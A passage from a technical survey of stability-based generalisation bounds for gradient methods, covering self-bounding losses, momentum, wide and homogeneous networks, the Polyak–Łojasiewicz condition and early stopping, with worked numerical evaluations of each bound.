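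### Letting the training loss replace L

The step from L to actual gradients can go further. The loss ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² of linear regression has no finite L on an unbounded parameter space, because its gradient grows with the prediction error. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, remove L entirely by using a property of smooth, nonnegative losses called self-bounding:

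‖∇f(w; z)‖ ≤ √(2β f(w; z)).

A gradient step of size 1/β lowers a β-smooth loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β), and a nonnegative loss cannot fall by more than its current value. An example that the model already fits well therefore produces only a small update, and an example with zero loss produces none.

Their notion, on-average model stability, measures the distance between parameters. An algorithm is ε-stable in this sense if

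E[ (1/n) Σ_i ‖A(S) − A(S^(i))‖² ] ≤ ε².

For convex losses and α_t ≤ 2/β, the recursion is the one behind the original convex theorem, except that a step on the differing example now adds at most α_t times the sum of the two gradient lengths. The self-bounding property turns these lengths into losses. Both runs have the same expected loss on their own version of the example, so

E δ_{t+1} ≤ E δ_t + (2√(2β) α_t/n) · E√f(w_t; z_i).

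Averaging over i and unrolling the recursion gives

(1/n) Σ_i E δ_T ≤ (2√(2β)/n) Σ_t α_t E√R_S(w_t).

The original bound on the distance was (2L/n) Σ_t α_t. The new bound replaces the constant L with √(2βR_S(w_t)), which falls as training proceeds. If the training loss falls fast enough, the sum stops growing with the number of epochs.

The conversion from distance to generalisation gap improves too. At a training example that the model fits exactly, the gradient is zero, so a small shift in the parameters raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the shift. Lei and Ying prove

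expected gap ≤ βε²/2 + ε√(2β E R_S(A(S))).

For an interpolating model the second term vanishes and only the squared term remains. Bounding ε² needs a recursion for the squared distance. For any p > 0,

E δ²_{t+1} ≤ (1 + p/n) E δ²_t + (8(1 + 1/p) β α_t²/n) · E f(w_t; z_i).

With p = n/T, the factors 1 + p/n multiply to at most e over the whole run.

Combining these results gives a bound with numbers in it. Suppose some parameters of length W fit every training example exactly, SGD starts at the origin and the step size α is at most 1/(2β). The standard analysis of SGD then gives Σ_t α² E R_S(w_t) ≤ αW², however long training lasts. After E epochs, once the training loss has reached zero,

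expected gap ≤ 4e(1 + E) β²αW²/n.

For β = 1, α = 0.1, W = 10, n = 60,000 and 100 epochs, this is 0.18, compared with 20 for the original convex bound with L = 1.

The new bound also depends on the labels, through W. For perpendicular inputs of length 1, random labels of 1 and −1, and the squared loss, the shortest parameters that fit the data have length √n, or about 245. The factor n then cancels, and the bound is 110 at the same settings, while an untrained model has a loss of only ½. Unlike uniform stability, the new bound gives a guarantee when a short solution fits the data but not when only a long one does. It still grows with the number of epochs, though far more slowly than the original bound in the favourable case.

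These bounds also lead to better rates for the excess risk. If some parameters achieve zero test loss, a single pass with a constant step size gives excess risk of order 1/n, whereas the bound of Hardt and colleagues gives 1/√n at best. For convex losses with kinks, Lei and Ying also obtain an excess risk of order 1/√n, but only with n² steps of size about n^{−3/2}, as small as the earlier analysis of such losses required.

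### Momentum

Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training at the expense of generalisation. For convex losses, averaging over the data gives a fairly reassuring answer. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, study updates of the form

m_t = θm_{t−1} + ∇f(w_t; z_{i_t}),  w_{t+1} = w_t − αm_t,

where θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous movement carries over. The proof expresses the difference between the twin runs' movements as a weighted sum of past gradient differences, then applies the self-bounding property. For smooth convex losses and step sizes up to (1 − θ)²/(β(1 + θ)(3 − θ)), the result is

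E δ²_{t+1} ≤ [ 2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ)³ + t/((1 − θ)²n) ] · (8eβα²/n) Σ_k E R_S(w_k).

With θ = 0 this matches the bound for plain SGD. Lei and colleagues conclude that momentum worsens stability by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − θ)^{3/2}, which is about 32 for the common choice θ = 0.9.

Much of that factor comes from longer steps. Momentum adds up past gradients, so SGD with momentum θ and step size α eventually moves the parameters as far as plain SGD with step size α/(1 − θ). At equal effective step sizes and equal training losses, the bound on the distance after 100 epochs is only about 1.3 times larger with θ = 0.9 than without momentum.

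Attia and Koren showed that the uniform stability of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a full-batch method with growing momentum, can deteriorate exponentially with the number of steps, even on a convex, smooth and Lipschitz loss. Lei and colleagues show that the on-average model stability of the stochastic version deteriorates at most polynomially. These results are compatible because they concern different algorithms and different notions of stability. An earlier upper bound for SGD with momentum, by Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, used uniform stability and required strong convexity and a momentum parameter far below the values used in practice.

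### Expansion still compounds

Without convexity, shared steps push the twin runs apart again, and averaging does not stop them. Lei and Ying give the non-convex version of their recursion:

E δ²_{t+1} ≤ (1 + p/n)(1 + α_tβ)² E δ²_t + (8(1 + 1/p) β α_t²/n) · E f(w_t; z_i).

The small training loss reduces the last term, but the expansion factor 1 + α_tβ is unchanged from the worst-case proof. With αβ = 1, the distance can double at every step, so making this term a thousand times smaller throughout training delays the point at which the bound becomes vacuous by only ten steps. Locally elastic stability has the same weakness. The non-convex bound of Deng and colleagues replaces part of L² with a separate Lipschitz constant for each example but keeps the same exponent on T.

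Lei and Ying prove a much smaller bound on the expansion when the average training loss is convex, even if the losses on single examples are not. Some shared examples then push the runs apart and others pull them together, but these effects cancel on average, and the squared distance grows on average by a factor of at most 1 + α²β² per step. For αβ = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of at most 1.6 over 100 steps, whereas the factor 1 + αβ would allow almost 14,000. At a constant step size the growth is still exponential, and it is far too large over an epoch of 60,000 steps. The theorem is useful when the squares of the step sizes have a small sum, for instance when each of T steps has size of order 1/√T.

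The proof allows negative curvature in the average loss only up to the order of the step size. Networks with hidden layers can exceed this, so a useful bound requires showing how much negative curvature the twin runs encounter. The lower bounds for uniform stability do not rule out such a bound, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether on-average stability has matching lower bounds. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) applies on-average model stability to shallow networks, whose architecture gives information about the curvature that a single constant β leaves out.

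## Bounds that use the structure of the network

The expansion factor 1 + αβ is for the worst case, where the loss curves downward as sharply as β permits. Using the actual downward curvature of a network's loss gives a smaller factor.

Suppose that between the two runs the curvature of the loss is at least −κ and at most β in every direction. For step sizes up to 2/β, a shared step multiplies the distance along any direction by a number between −1 and 1 + ακ, so the expansion factor is 1 + ακ. In full-batch gradient descent the differing example adds at most 2αL/n at every step, and the recursion gives

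δ_T ≤ (2L/(κn)) (e^{ακT} − 1).

When ακT is below 1, this bound is less than twice the convex bound of 2αLT/n, so the exponential growth matters only once the step sizes add up to more than about 1/κ.

### Why wide networks have little downward curvature

Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, used the fact that κ shrinks as a network gets wider. Their network has one hidden layer of m units and computes

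Φ(w; x) = Σ_k u_k φ(⟨w_k, x⟩),

where w_k holds the weights into unit k, φ is a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, and each u_k stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. Full-batch gradient descent trains the w_k on the squared loss ½(Φ − y)². The matrix of second derivatives of this loss is

∇Φ ∇Φᵀ + (Φ − y) ∇²Φ.

The term ∇Φ ∇Φᵀ never curves downward. The other term, (Φ − y)∇²Φ, can, but it is small in a wide network. The weights of one unit affect only that unit's contribution to the output, so ∇²Φ is block diagonal, with one block per unit, and each block has a factor 1/√m. The norm of ∇²Φ is the largest norm among its blocks. For inputs of length at most 1, this gives κ ≤ c|Φ − y|/√m, where c is the largest second derivative of φ. As the width grows, κ falls while β stays about the same, because the upward curvature does not shrink.

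If the prediction error Φ − y were bounded by a constant, the factor e^{ακT} would be too once the width m exceeded about (αT)². But the proof uses κ at points between the twin runs, where the error can grow with the distance between them. Richards and Kuzborskij limit that distance to order √(αT), which raises the required width to order (αT)³. To bound the test loss, they also have to show that training succeeds, and they need a width of order (αT)⁵.

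*Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, by Lei, Jin and Ying, uses the fact that the twin runs train on almost the same data. Their distance is then only of order (αT)^{3/2}/n, and the width condition for the generalisation gap becomes

m ≳ (αT)² + (αT)⁵/n².

Up to αT = n^{2/3}, which is about 1,500 for 60,000 examples, the (αT)² term dominates.

Both theorems have explicit constants. The table evaluates them for sigmoid units, inputs of length 1, labels of 1 and −1, 60,000 examples, a step size of 1 and a loss limit of 1. The network initially predicts 0 everywhere. The last column gives the 2022 bound on the expected gap, assuming only that the training loss never exceeds its initial value of ½.

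| Steps | Width, 2021 condition | Width, 2022 condition | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,800 | 30 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 1.7 million | 3,000 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 billion | 380,000 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 trillion | 790 million | 0.15 |

For comparison, the worst-case factor 1 + αβ, with β about 0.16 here, would let the distance grow 2.5 million-fold in 100 steps. All four bounds are well below ½, the loss of a network that always predicts 0, so they are non-vacuous for a non-convex model trained with a constant step size.

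However, networks learn little in the number of steps these guarantees cover. Near the starting point, the upward curvatures of the average loss sum to at most 1/16 over all directions. At most 62 directions therefore have a curvature above 0.001, and 1,000 steps reduce the error substantially only along those. Fitting 60,000 separate images takes far longer. A network that has fitted random labels of 1 and −1 has a squared loss of at least ½ on new examples, so its generalisation gap is at least ½. The bound stays below ½ until about step 29,000, so no network that meets the width condition can fit random labels sooner.

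The required width is much larger for SGD. Lei, Jin and Ying must control the curvature of the loss on every single example, so they need a width of order (αT)³. T also counts steps on single examples, so one epoch on 60,000 examples at α = 0.1 gives αT = 6,000, and their condition requires about 380 billion units. The width is more reasonable for one pass with the textbook step size of order 1/√n. If the best parameters have bounded size, they obtain an excess risk of order 1/√n at a width of order n^{3/2}, or about 15 million units for 60,000 examples. The 2021 condition would require order n^{5/2}, or about 900 billion.

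Richards and Kuzborskij show that if the network is wide enough, the labels contain no noise and some network fits them exactly, the expected gap is of order ‖ŵ − w_0‖²/n, where ŵ is the interpolating network closest to the starting point w_0. This bound has the same form as the best one for convex losses, with the squared distance in place of W², so it too distinguishes simple patterns from random labels.

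### Downward curvature that fades as the loss falls

The factor Φ − y in the formula for κ means that hilltops flatten as the network fits its data. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, make full use of this for the logistic loss log(1 + e^{−yΦ}), whose slope never exceeds its value. For shallow networks of the same form, with inputs of length at most 1, they show that the curvature of the training loss in any direction is at least

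−(c/√m) R_S(w).

Over a whole run, the expansion is then roughly the exponential of (αc/√m) Σ_t R_S(w_t). With a fixed κ, T would replace the sum. If the training loss falls like 1/t, the sum grows only like log T, so a much narrower network is enough to keep the expansion bounded.

Let D be the distance from the starting point to some weights with training loss 1/T. If the activation has slope at most 1 and m ≥ 64²c²D⁴, then with a suitable constant step size

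expected gap ≤ 24D²/n.

The size of D depends on the data. Taheri and Thrampoulidis assume that the data are separable by the neural tangent kernel (NTK), meaning that a linear classifier using the gradients ∇Φ(w_0; x) at the initial weights as fixed features gets every example right by a margin of at least s. For a fixed margin, D is then of order log T, so a width of order log⁴ n and about n steps give a test loss of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

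The required width grows only as log⁴ n, but the constants and the margin affect it more than the logarithm does. With 60,000 examples, 60,000 steps and the softplus activation log(1 + e^u), for which c = 1/4, a training loss of 1/60,000 requires outputs of about 11. The network's output changes by at most the distance the weights move, so D is at least 11. The theorem then requires at least 3.7 million units, and its bound is at least 0.048. Moving the weights a distance D along the separating direction raises each output by about sD, where s is the margin. With a margin of 0.5, D is therefore about 22, the width 60 million and the bound 0.19. With a margin of 0.1, the width is 37 billion and the bound is 4.8, which is higher than the logistic loss of an untrained network, 0.69.

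### Whether these networks learn features

In a sufficiently wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves like its linear approximation around w_0, which has the gradients ∇Φ(w_0; x) as fixed features. Neither Richards and Kuzborskij nor Taheri and Thrampoulidis replace the network by this approximation in their proofs, and both present this as an advance. Lei, Jin and Ying use a step size that does not depend on m or n, and conclude that their result lies outside the NTK regime.

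The width conditions nevertheless keep the networks almost linear. By Taylor's theorem, the network's prediction differs from its linear approximation by at most

c‖w − w_0‖²/(2√m).

If the loss falls during gradient descent, the weights move at most √(2αT R_S(w_0)) from their starting point. For labels of 1 and −1 and a network that starts at 0, substituting this distance and the width condition of Lei, Jin and Ying into the formula gives a difference of at most 1/8 at every step. Taheri and Thrampoulidis prove that the weights stay within 4D of the start, and their width condition also limits the difference to 1/8, while the outputs grow to about 11.

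These theorems cover networks that behave like linear models on fixed random features, but not networks whose hidden units learn new features. Training a linear model with a convex loss is a convex problem, which is why the bounds resemble those for convex problems. Richards and Kuzborskij cite evidence that the linear approximation may be accurate only for networks much wider than those used in practice.

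### Deep networks near their starting point

In 2025, Taheri and co-authors extended the shallow-network result to deep networks with smooth activations. For K layers and margin s, their bound on the test loss is of order e^{O(K)}/(s²n), and the required width is of order 1/s^{6K+4}. With three layers and a margin of 0.1, the required width is 10²², ignoring constants.

Rectified linear units need a different argument because their second derivative is zero away from the kink and undefined at it, which leaves no ∇²Φ to control. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, bound how many units can switch on or off while the weights stay near a reference network. The network is still almost linear in its weights there, but the error of the linear approximation shrinks only like m^{−1/6} in the width m, so halving it takes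 64 times the width. Their generalisation bound uses Rademacher complexity instead of stability. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs, and they apply it only to the networks that gradient descent can reach.

This removes the exponential dependence on depth. For NTK-separable data with margin s, a K-layer network trained on n examples has a test loss of order K⁶/(s²n) at a width of order K¹⁶/s⁸, up to logarithms. With three layers, a margin of 0.1 and 60,000 examples, the rate is about 1.2 and the width about 4 × 10¹⁵, before constants, so neither the smooth nor the rectified result is of much use for a network of practical size.

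For regression, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that both gradient descent and SGD reach the best possible rate for kernel methods, with a width that grows only polynomially in the depth, n and the input dimension. The paper again works in the NTK regime, so the theory of deep networks near initialisation now matches the rates of kernel theory but does not go beyond that theory.

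### Gauss–Newton steps

Training methods that correct each step for curvature complicate the twin-run argument. In a stochastic Gauss–Newton method, each step multiplies the loss gradient by H⁻¹, where H is a matrix built from the gradients of the network's predictions on past batches, plus a damping term λI. Once one of the twin runs has used the differing example, their matrices differ, so the runs apply different maps even on shared examples.

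Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, bounds this extra divergence for wide, deep, smooth networks whose parameters a projection keeps in a bounded region. For k steps on batches of B examples and a fixed damping λ, the distance between the runs, measured with H, is of order

√(Bk)/m^{1/4} + (Bk/√λ)(1/n + 1/√m) + B√k/√m.

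Converting the distance into a difference in loss multiplies the bound by another 1/√λ. At infinite width only Bk/(λn) remains, which is the number of epochs divided by λ. The bound therefore grows with the number of epochs, as the convex SGD bound does. Stronger damping makes it smaller, but Cayci's bound on the training error contains a term that grows in proportion to λ.

Getting near that limit requires √(Bk)/m^{1/4} to be small. Over a fixed number of epochs, this means a width m well above n², which is 3.6 billion for 60,000 examples. Cayci also assumes that the prediction gradients of different training examples stay clearly independent throughout the region, and notes that this holds once m is of order n² log n.

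A better bound follows if the smallest eigenvalue of the accumulated matrix, without damping, grows steadily during training. Cayci calls such runs benign. An overparameterised network can hardly meet this condition. After k steps the undamped matrix has rank at most Bk, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero at least until Bk reaches the number of parameters. At a width of n² log n, that takes more than n epochs.

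### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A different structural assumption makes it unnecessary to follow the path of the twin runs at all. The training loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant μ > 0 if, for all parameters in the region that training visits,

‖∇R_S(w)‖² ≥ 2μ (R_S(w) − min R_S).

Under this condition, the gradient is zero only at a global minimum, but the loss may still be non-convex and have many global minima, for instance along a curve. Strongly convex losses satisfy the condition, and so does linear regression, even with more parameters than examples. Richards and Kuzborskij note that it also holds, with high probability over the initial weights, along the path of gradient descent in sufficiently wide networks.

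Under this condition, gradient descent converges quickly with a constant step size α ≤ 1/β. Each step lowers the training loss by at least (α/2)‖∇R_S‖², which by the condition is at least αμ times the remaining excess loss. The excess loss is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − αμ at every step, and the step size doesn't need to decay.

In 2018 Charles and Papailiopoulos used the condition to bound the stability of any algorithm that converges to a global minimum. Richards and Kuzborskij summarise the result for gradient descent as an expected gap of order β/(μn), which does not grow with T. For a model that interpolates, the 1/n factor follows from a short argument.

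Let w′ fit every example of S′, the neighbouring set in which a new example has replaced z_i. On the original set S, only z_i can then have a non-zero loss, so R_S(w′) = f(w′; z_i)/n. The fitted examples contribute no gradient either, so ∇R_S(w′) = ∇f(w′; z_i)/n, with length at most L/n. If S can also be fitted exactly, min R_S is zero, and the PL condition gives

f(w′; z_i) ≤ L²/(2μn).

The left side is the loss of a model on an example it did not train on, and its average is the expected test loss. The argument does not depend on the number or size of the steps.

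The same argument shows why the bound fails for overparameterised models. By the self-bounding property, ‖∇f(w′; z_i)‖² is at most 2βf(w′; z_i). Inserting this in place of L² gives

μ f(w′; z_i) ≤ (β/n) f(w′; z_i),

so either the loss on the unseen example is exactly zero or μ ≤ β/n. A PL constant that covers a training set for which an interpolating model makes any error on the held-out example therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Then β/(μn) is at least 1, and L²/(2μn) is at least L²/(2β), however large n is. Richards and Kuzborskij reach a similar verdict for wide networks from known estimates of the kernel. For typical random inputs with d coordinates, β/μ grows like n/d, which cancels the 1/n.

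The condition is useful when the data determine the parameters, as in linear regression with many more examples than parameters. In that case, μ need not shrink as n grows, and the model cannot fit arbitrary labels.

### Homogeneous networks

The bounds for wide networks shrink κ, and the PL bounds avoid expansion by using only the end point. The assumptions behind both are doubtful for feature-learning networks of ordinary width, and the general theorem for non-convex losses still requires step sizes of order 1/t. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by measuring distance differently.

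A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number r multiplies its output by r^H. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Layers that normalise their weights to unit length do not add to H, so a deep network with three ordinary layers after a stack of normalised ones has H = 3. Scaling all the weights by r never changes the sign of the output, so the network's class predictions depend only on the direction v = w/‖w‖, a point on the unit sphere.

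Ma and colleagues train with the loss max{0, −yΦ(w; x)}, which is also H-homogeneous. Its gradient at w is ‖w‖^{H−1} times its gradient at v, and a movement of w by a given length turns its direction by that length divided by ‖w‖. A step of size α_t therefore acts on the sphere like a step of size

α_t ‖w_t‖^{H−2}.

For H = 3 the effective step is α_t‖w_t‖. A step on a misclassified example has a component that shortens w, because the inner product of w with the gradient equals H times the loss. If the loss on the sphere stays above a fixed level, the weights keep shrinking. When they shrink like 1/√t, step sizes of order 1/√t have an effective size of order 1/t, and the burn-in argument applies on the sphere. The theorem shows that infinitely many suitable schedules exist, but it does not cover every schedule of order 1/√t. The natural schedule, c/(t‖w_t‖), depends on the current length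 of the weights.

The bound concerns losses evaluated at v. Let b be the lowest test loss that any direction achieves, M the largest loss on the sphere, and c_0 ≥ 1 a constant set by the step sizes. For a loss that is L-Lipschitz and β-smooth on the sphere,

expected gap ≤ (1 + 1/p)(Lq)^{1/(p+1)} · T^{p/(p+1)}/n,

with p = (4c_0/b)(M + β/H) and q = 8c_0L/(Hb). This is the form of the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, with p in place of βc. In that theorem a small c makes the exponent small, but here M is at least b, so p is at least 4 and the exponent at least 0.8. To allow kinks, Ma and colleagues let the gradient differ by up to ζ from that of a smooth function, which replaces L in q by L + ζn. If ζ stays fixed as n grows, the bound for a fixed number of epochs no longer shrinks.

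Ma and colleagues illustrate their assumptions with a simple loss, (v_1² + 2v_2²)^{3/2}, for which b = 1, M = 2.83, L = 8.5, β = 17 and H = 3. Even with c_0 = 1 this gives p ≈ 34. For 60,000 examples the bound is 0.87 after one epoch, 1.7 after two and 2.5 after three. The largest possible gap is 1.83, so the bound is vacuous by the third epoch, although the theorem allows larger steps in the parameters. Halving the bound at a fixed number of epochs would take about 33 billion times as much data.

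The larger steps helped training in experiments. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, step sizes of order 1/√t gave faster convergence and better accuracy than step sizes of order 1/t. On a smaller three-layer network, the schedule 1/(t‖w_t‖) reached a training accuracy similar to that of 1/√t, and both did better than 1/t. The experiments did not evaluate the bound.

The theorem also assumes that the training loss on the sphere never falls below b/2, half the lowest achievable test loss. Ma and colleagues argue that this is necessary because the test loss is always at least b, so once the training loss is below b/2, the gap stays above b/2 however much data there is. They are right, but the assumption excludes every network that fits noisy labels. The theorem also excludes data without noise, because b is then zero and p is infinite. It therefore covers only noisy data that the network has not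 fitted, which is the case that the random-label experiment leaves open.

### Interpolation with the smallest weights

All the bounds on twin runs so far compare parameters. Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, for example if their hidden units are in a different order, so a large parameter divergence need not mean that the predictions differ. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* compares predictions instead. It studies the smallest-weight interpolating networks, an idealisation of gradient descent run for a very long time, and defines stability as a small change in output when a fresh draw replaces one example.

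The theorem requires that some network of the same kind can fit the data with weight matrices of size at most B, however large n grows. The low-rank layer must be almost rank one, so that essentially a single number passes through it, and with high probability that number must change by at most ε when one example changes. The later layers preserve this stability because the network must output 1 and −1 with small weights. If the number were close to zero, the later layers would need large weights to amplify it. The number therefore stays away from zero, and the later layers must act on it in the same way in the networks trained with and without the change.

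For K layers with the narrow layer at position k, the output changes by at most

C(1 + B^{2K−k+1} + aB^{3K−k+1}) ε,

where C is a universal constant and a measures how far the layer is from rank one. The number of training steps does not appear, and the proof needs no Lipschitz constant or smoothness in the parameters.

In a deep network, the bound is very sensitive to B. For ten layers, a perfectly rank-one third layer and B = 2, the factor in front of ε is about 262,000C. If the narrow layer's number were stable to within 1/n, with n = 60,000, the output could still change by 4.4C, which is more than the distance between the two labels if C is 1. With B = 1.1, the factor is about 6.6C and the bound is about 0.0001C.

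The theorem also assumes that the early layers are stable. The paper conjectures that trained deep networks often consist of a stable sub-network followed by several low-rank layers, and reports experiments that support this, but does not prove that training produces such a sub-network.

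## Early stopping and the limit on total step size

Most of the bounds discussed so far grow with the sum of the step sizes, so they stay small if training stops early enough. But a model trained for only a few steps has learned little, so its small generalisation gap is of no use. Choosing when to stop requires considering the excess risk, which includes both the gap and what the model has failed to learn.

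### The best total step size

Let w* be the parameters with the lowest test loss. They do not depend on the training set, so their expected training loss equals their test loss. The expected excess risk of a trained model w is therefore exactly

E[R(w) − R_S(w)] + E[R_S(w) − R_S(w*)].

Stability limits the first expectation, which is the generalisation gap. The second is at most the optimisation error, the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum.

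Hardt and colleagues bound both parts for convex, smooth, L-Lipschitz losses when SGD returns the average of its iterates. Let D be the distance from the starting point to w*. (They measure it to the minimiser of the training loss, but the argument works for any fixed point.) A classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin limits the optimisation part to D²/(2αT) + αL²/2. Averaging halves the convex stability bound, which becomes αTL²/n. Together,

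excess risk ≤ D²/(2αT) + αTL²/n + αL²/2.

The term D²/(2αT) falls with training and αTL²/n rises, and both depend on α and T only through the total step size αT. Their sum is smallest when

αT = (D/L)√(n/2).

For L = D = 1 and n = 60,000, the best total step size is 173. At α = 0.1, SGD reaches this total after 1,732 single-example steps, or about 3% of an epoch. The two terms then add up to 0.006.

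The remaining term, αL²/2, does not depend on T. SGD follows the gradient of one example at a time, so with a constant step size it keeps jittering around the minimum. At α = 0.1 this costs 0.05, almost nine times as much as the other two terms combined. Hardt and colleagues therefore choose the best α for each T, which gives

excess risk ≤ DL √(1/T + 2/n).

| Epochs | Best step size | Total step size | Bound on excess risk |
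|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0024 | 141 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 0.00028 | 169 | 0.0059 |
| 100 | 0.000029 | 173 | 0.0058 |

Extra epochs barely change the total step size but split it into smaller steps, which lowers the bound by at most 18%. Older theory gives a better guarantee for a single pass, DL/√n (0.0041 here), because every example is new when SGD uses it. The multi-epoch theorem therefore allows many epochs but does not show that they improve on a single pass.

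Ordinary training goes far beyond this limit. With batches of 128 examples, a hundred epochs at α = 0.1 have a total step size of about 4,700, which is 27 times the best value. Halving the step size at a fixed number of epochs halves the total. In Hardt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it also roughly halved the measured gap.

The limit is higher when some parameters fit the data well. For smooth, nonnegative convex losses, Lei and colleagues obtain an excess risk of order √(R*/n) for SGD with momentum, where R* is the lowest achievable test loss. Their result allows any number of epochs beyond the first few, with a step size that shrinks like 1/T to keep the total step size, counting the momentum, of order √(n/R*). For 60,000 examples, that is about 1,100 if R* is 0.05 and 2,400 if R* is 0.01. Once R* falls below 1/n, the total is of order n, which for plain SGD at α = 0.1 means ten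 epochs. If the 2023 conjecture of Zhang and colleagues is right, training beyond that total may do no damage on noise-free data.

### A fast method cannot also be very stable

A faster optimiser reduces the optimisation error sooner, but this does not lower the best achievable sum. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, consider all convex, β-smooth losses on a region of size R, and all data distributions. For every iterative method and every T, they prove that

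worst-case ε + worst-case optimisation error ≥ βR²/(C√n),

where C is a universal constant. The proof is short. The left side is an upper bound on the excess risk, and no method can have a worst-case excess risk below the right side.

The theorem also limits how fast any method with known stability can converge. Let a = βR²/C and suppose ε ≤ s(T)/n. The optimisation error is then at least a/√n − s(T)/n. If this error doesn't depend on n, we can choose n = 4s(T)²/a², and the lower bound becomes a²/(4s(T)). Gradient descent has s(T) proportional to T, so it cannot converge faster than 1/T, the rate it achieves. Nesterov's accelerated method converges like 1/T², so its stability must worsen at least as fast as T²/n.

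Balancing the two parts gives the stopping time. Up to constants, gradient descent should stop after √n steps and the accelerated method after n^{1/4}, or about 245 and 16 steps for 60,000 examples. Both then have an excess risk of order 1/√n, so acceleration saves computation without improving the final model.

The inequality limits how stable a fast method can be, but a method can be far less stable than that limit. Chen and colleagues proved that the accelerated method's stability is of order T²/n for quadratic losses and conjectured the same for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren (2021), in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, disproved the conjecture by showing that the method's stability can deteriorate exponentially with T. The trade-off is also a worst-case result over data distributions, so it does not rule out fast and accurate training on data without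 noise.

### One extra epoch when the loss has kinks

For losses with kinks, the total step size is not the only limit. Vansover-Hager and colleagues study convex Lipschitz losses with parameters confined to a ball of radius 1. One epoch of SGD with α of order 1/√n achieves the best possible excess risk, which is also of order 1/√n. From the end of the second epoch onwards, they prove that the worst-case excess risk is of order

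1/(αT) + α√T,

up to a constant ceiling. If α stays at 1/√n, then α√T is already √2 after two epochs. A single additional epoch can therefore raise the excess risk from 1/√n to a constant that no amount of data reduces.

Choosing a better step size helps only partly. For a fixed T, the best choice is α = T^{−3/4}, which gives an excess risk of order T^{−1/4}. Ignoring constants, that is 0.054 after two epochs on 60,000 examples, compared with 0.004 after one. The multi-epoch rate falls to 1/√n only when T reaches n², which takes n epochs of very small steps.

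The construction starts from a collection of more than 2^n directions, no two of them closely aligned. These fit into a space whose dimension is proportional to n, and the final model has about 512 parameters per training example. Each example is a random subset of the collection, and includes any given direction with probability ½. The loss on an example is flat unless the parameters point far enough along some direction in its subset, in which case it rises. A given direction is missing from all n training subsets with probability 2^{−n}, so with more than 2^n directions, at least one is probably missing from all of them. Moving far enough along that direction leaves the training loss unchanged but raises the loss on half of new examples.

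SGD would never leave the origin on this loss alone, because the loss is flat there. The construction therefore adds a term that is the same for every example and has a kink at the origin. Zero is one of several valid gradients at the kink, so SGD can stay there for the whole first epoch. Later gradients then push a few coordinates at a time towards the missing direction, and after T steps the parameters have moved a distance of order α√T along it. These gradients must depend on which direction is missing, which depends on the whole training set. The proof uses the parameters to store an encoding of the examples SGD has already used, so that later gradients can depend on them.

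The result concerns rates. For 34 or more epochs, the explicit constant in the proof is about 0.00004, while the one-epoch guarantee for the same loss is 3/√n or slightly more. The proven harm therefore exceeds the one-epoch guarantee only for data sets of several billion examples.

### Why stability is uninformative in the first epoch

The stability bound for losses with kinks contains the same term α√T. At α = 1/√n this term is constant after one epoch, although the test loss is then nearly optimal. A sharper proof would not help, because the gap itself can be this large. Vansover-Hager and colleagues construct a problem in which one epoch of SGD leaves the training loss of order α√n above its minimum. They choose a direction that occurs in all of the first n/16 examples, in none of the later ones, and in hardly any new examples. SGD stays at the origin for n/16 steps and then moves along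 this direction, with no gradient from the later examples to oppose it. This raises the loss on the early examples, and so the training loss, but barely changes the test loss, so the gap is in the opposite direction from overfitting.

In the first epoch every example is new, so SGD is in effect minimising the test loss directly, and the guarantee does not involve the gap. This argument fails as soon as SGD reuses an example. From the second epoch, adding the stability bound to the optimisation error gives an upper bound of order 1/(αT) + α√T + αT/n. For up to n epochs, αT/n is no larger than α√T, so the upper bound matches the lower bound. If SGD picks examples independently, the lower bound applies only after order n log n steps, about eleven epochs for 60,000 examples, because SGD must first use every example.

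For smooth losses, the three-term bound from the start of this section rules out such a sudden collapse. With α = 1/√n, L = D = 1 and 60,000 examples, the bound is 0.008 after one epoch, 0.011 after two and 0.043 after ten. Vansover-Hager and colleagues left open whether the risk on a bounded region rises this way.

That question was still open in February 2026, judging by the closest later work. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that full-batch gradient descent on losses with kinks can have an excess risk of order √(αT/n^{1.5}). Earlier lower bounds of polynomial size depended on α√T, which is negligible when the steps are tiny, but the new bound shows that the total step size matters even then. The new bound becomes constant when αT reaches n^{1.5}, about 15 million for 60,000 examples, whereas the upper bound becomes constant at around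 60,000. Burla and Livni also construct a problem with six parameters per example in which every parameter setting whose training loss is within order n^{−3/2} of the minimum has a constant excess risk. An optimiser can avoid this only by stopping short of the minimum. They state that their lower bounds do not cover smooth losses and call extending them an important challenge.

### When long training does no harm

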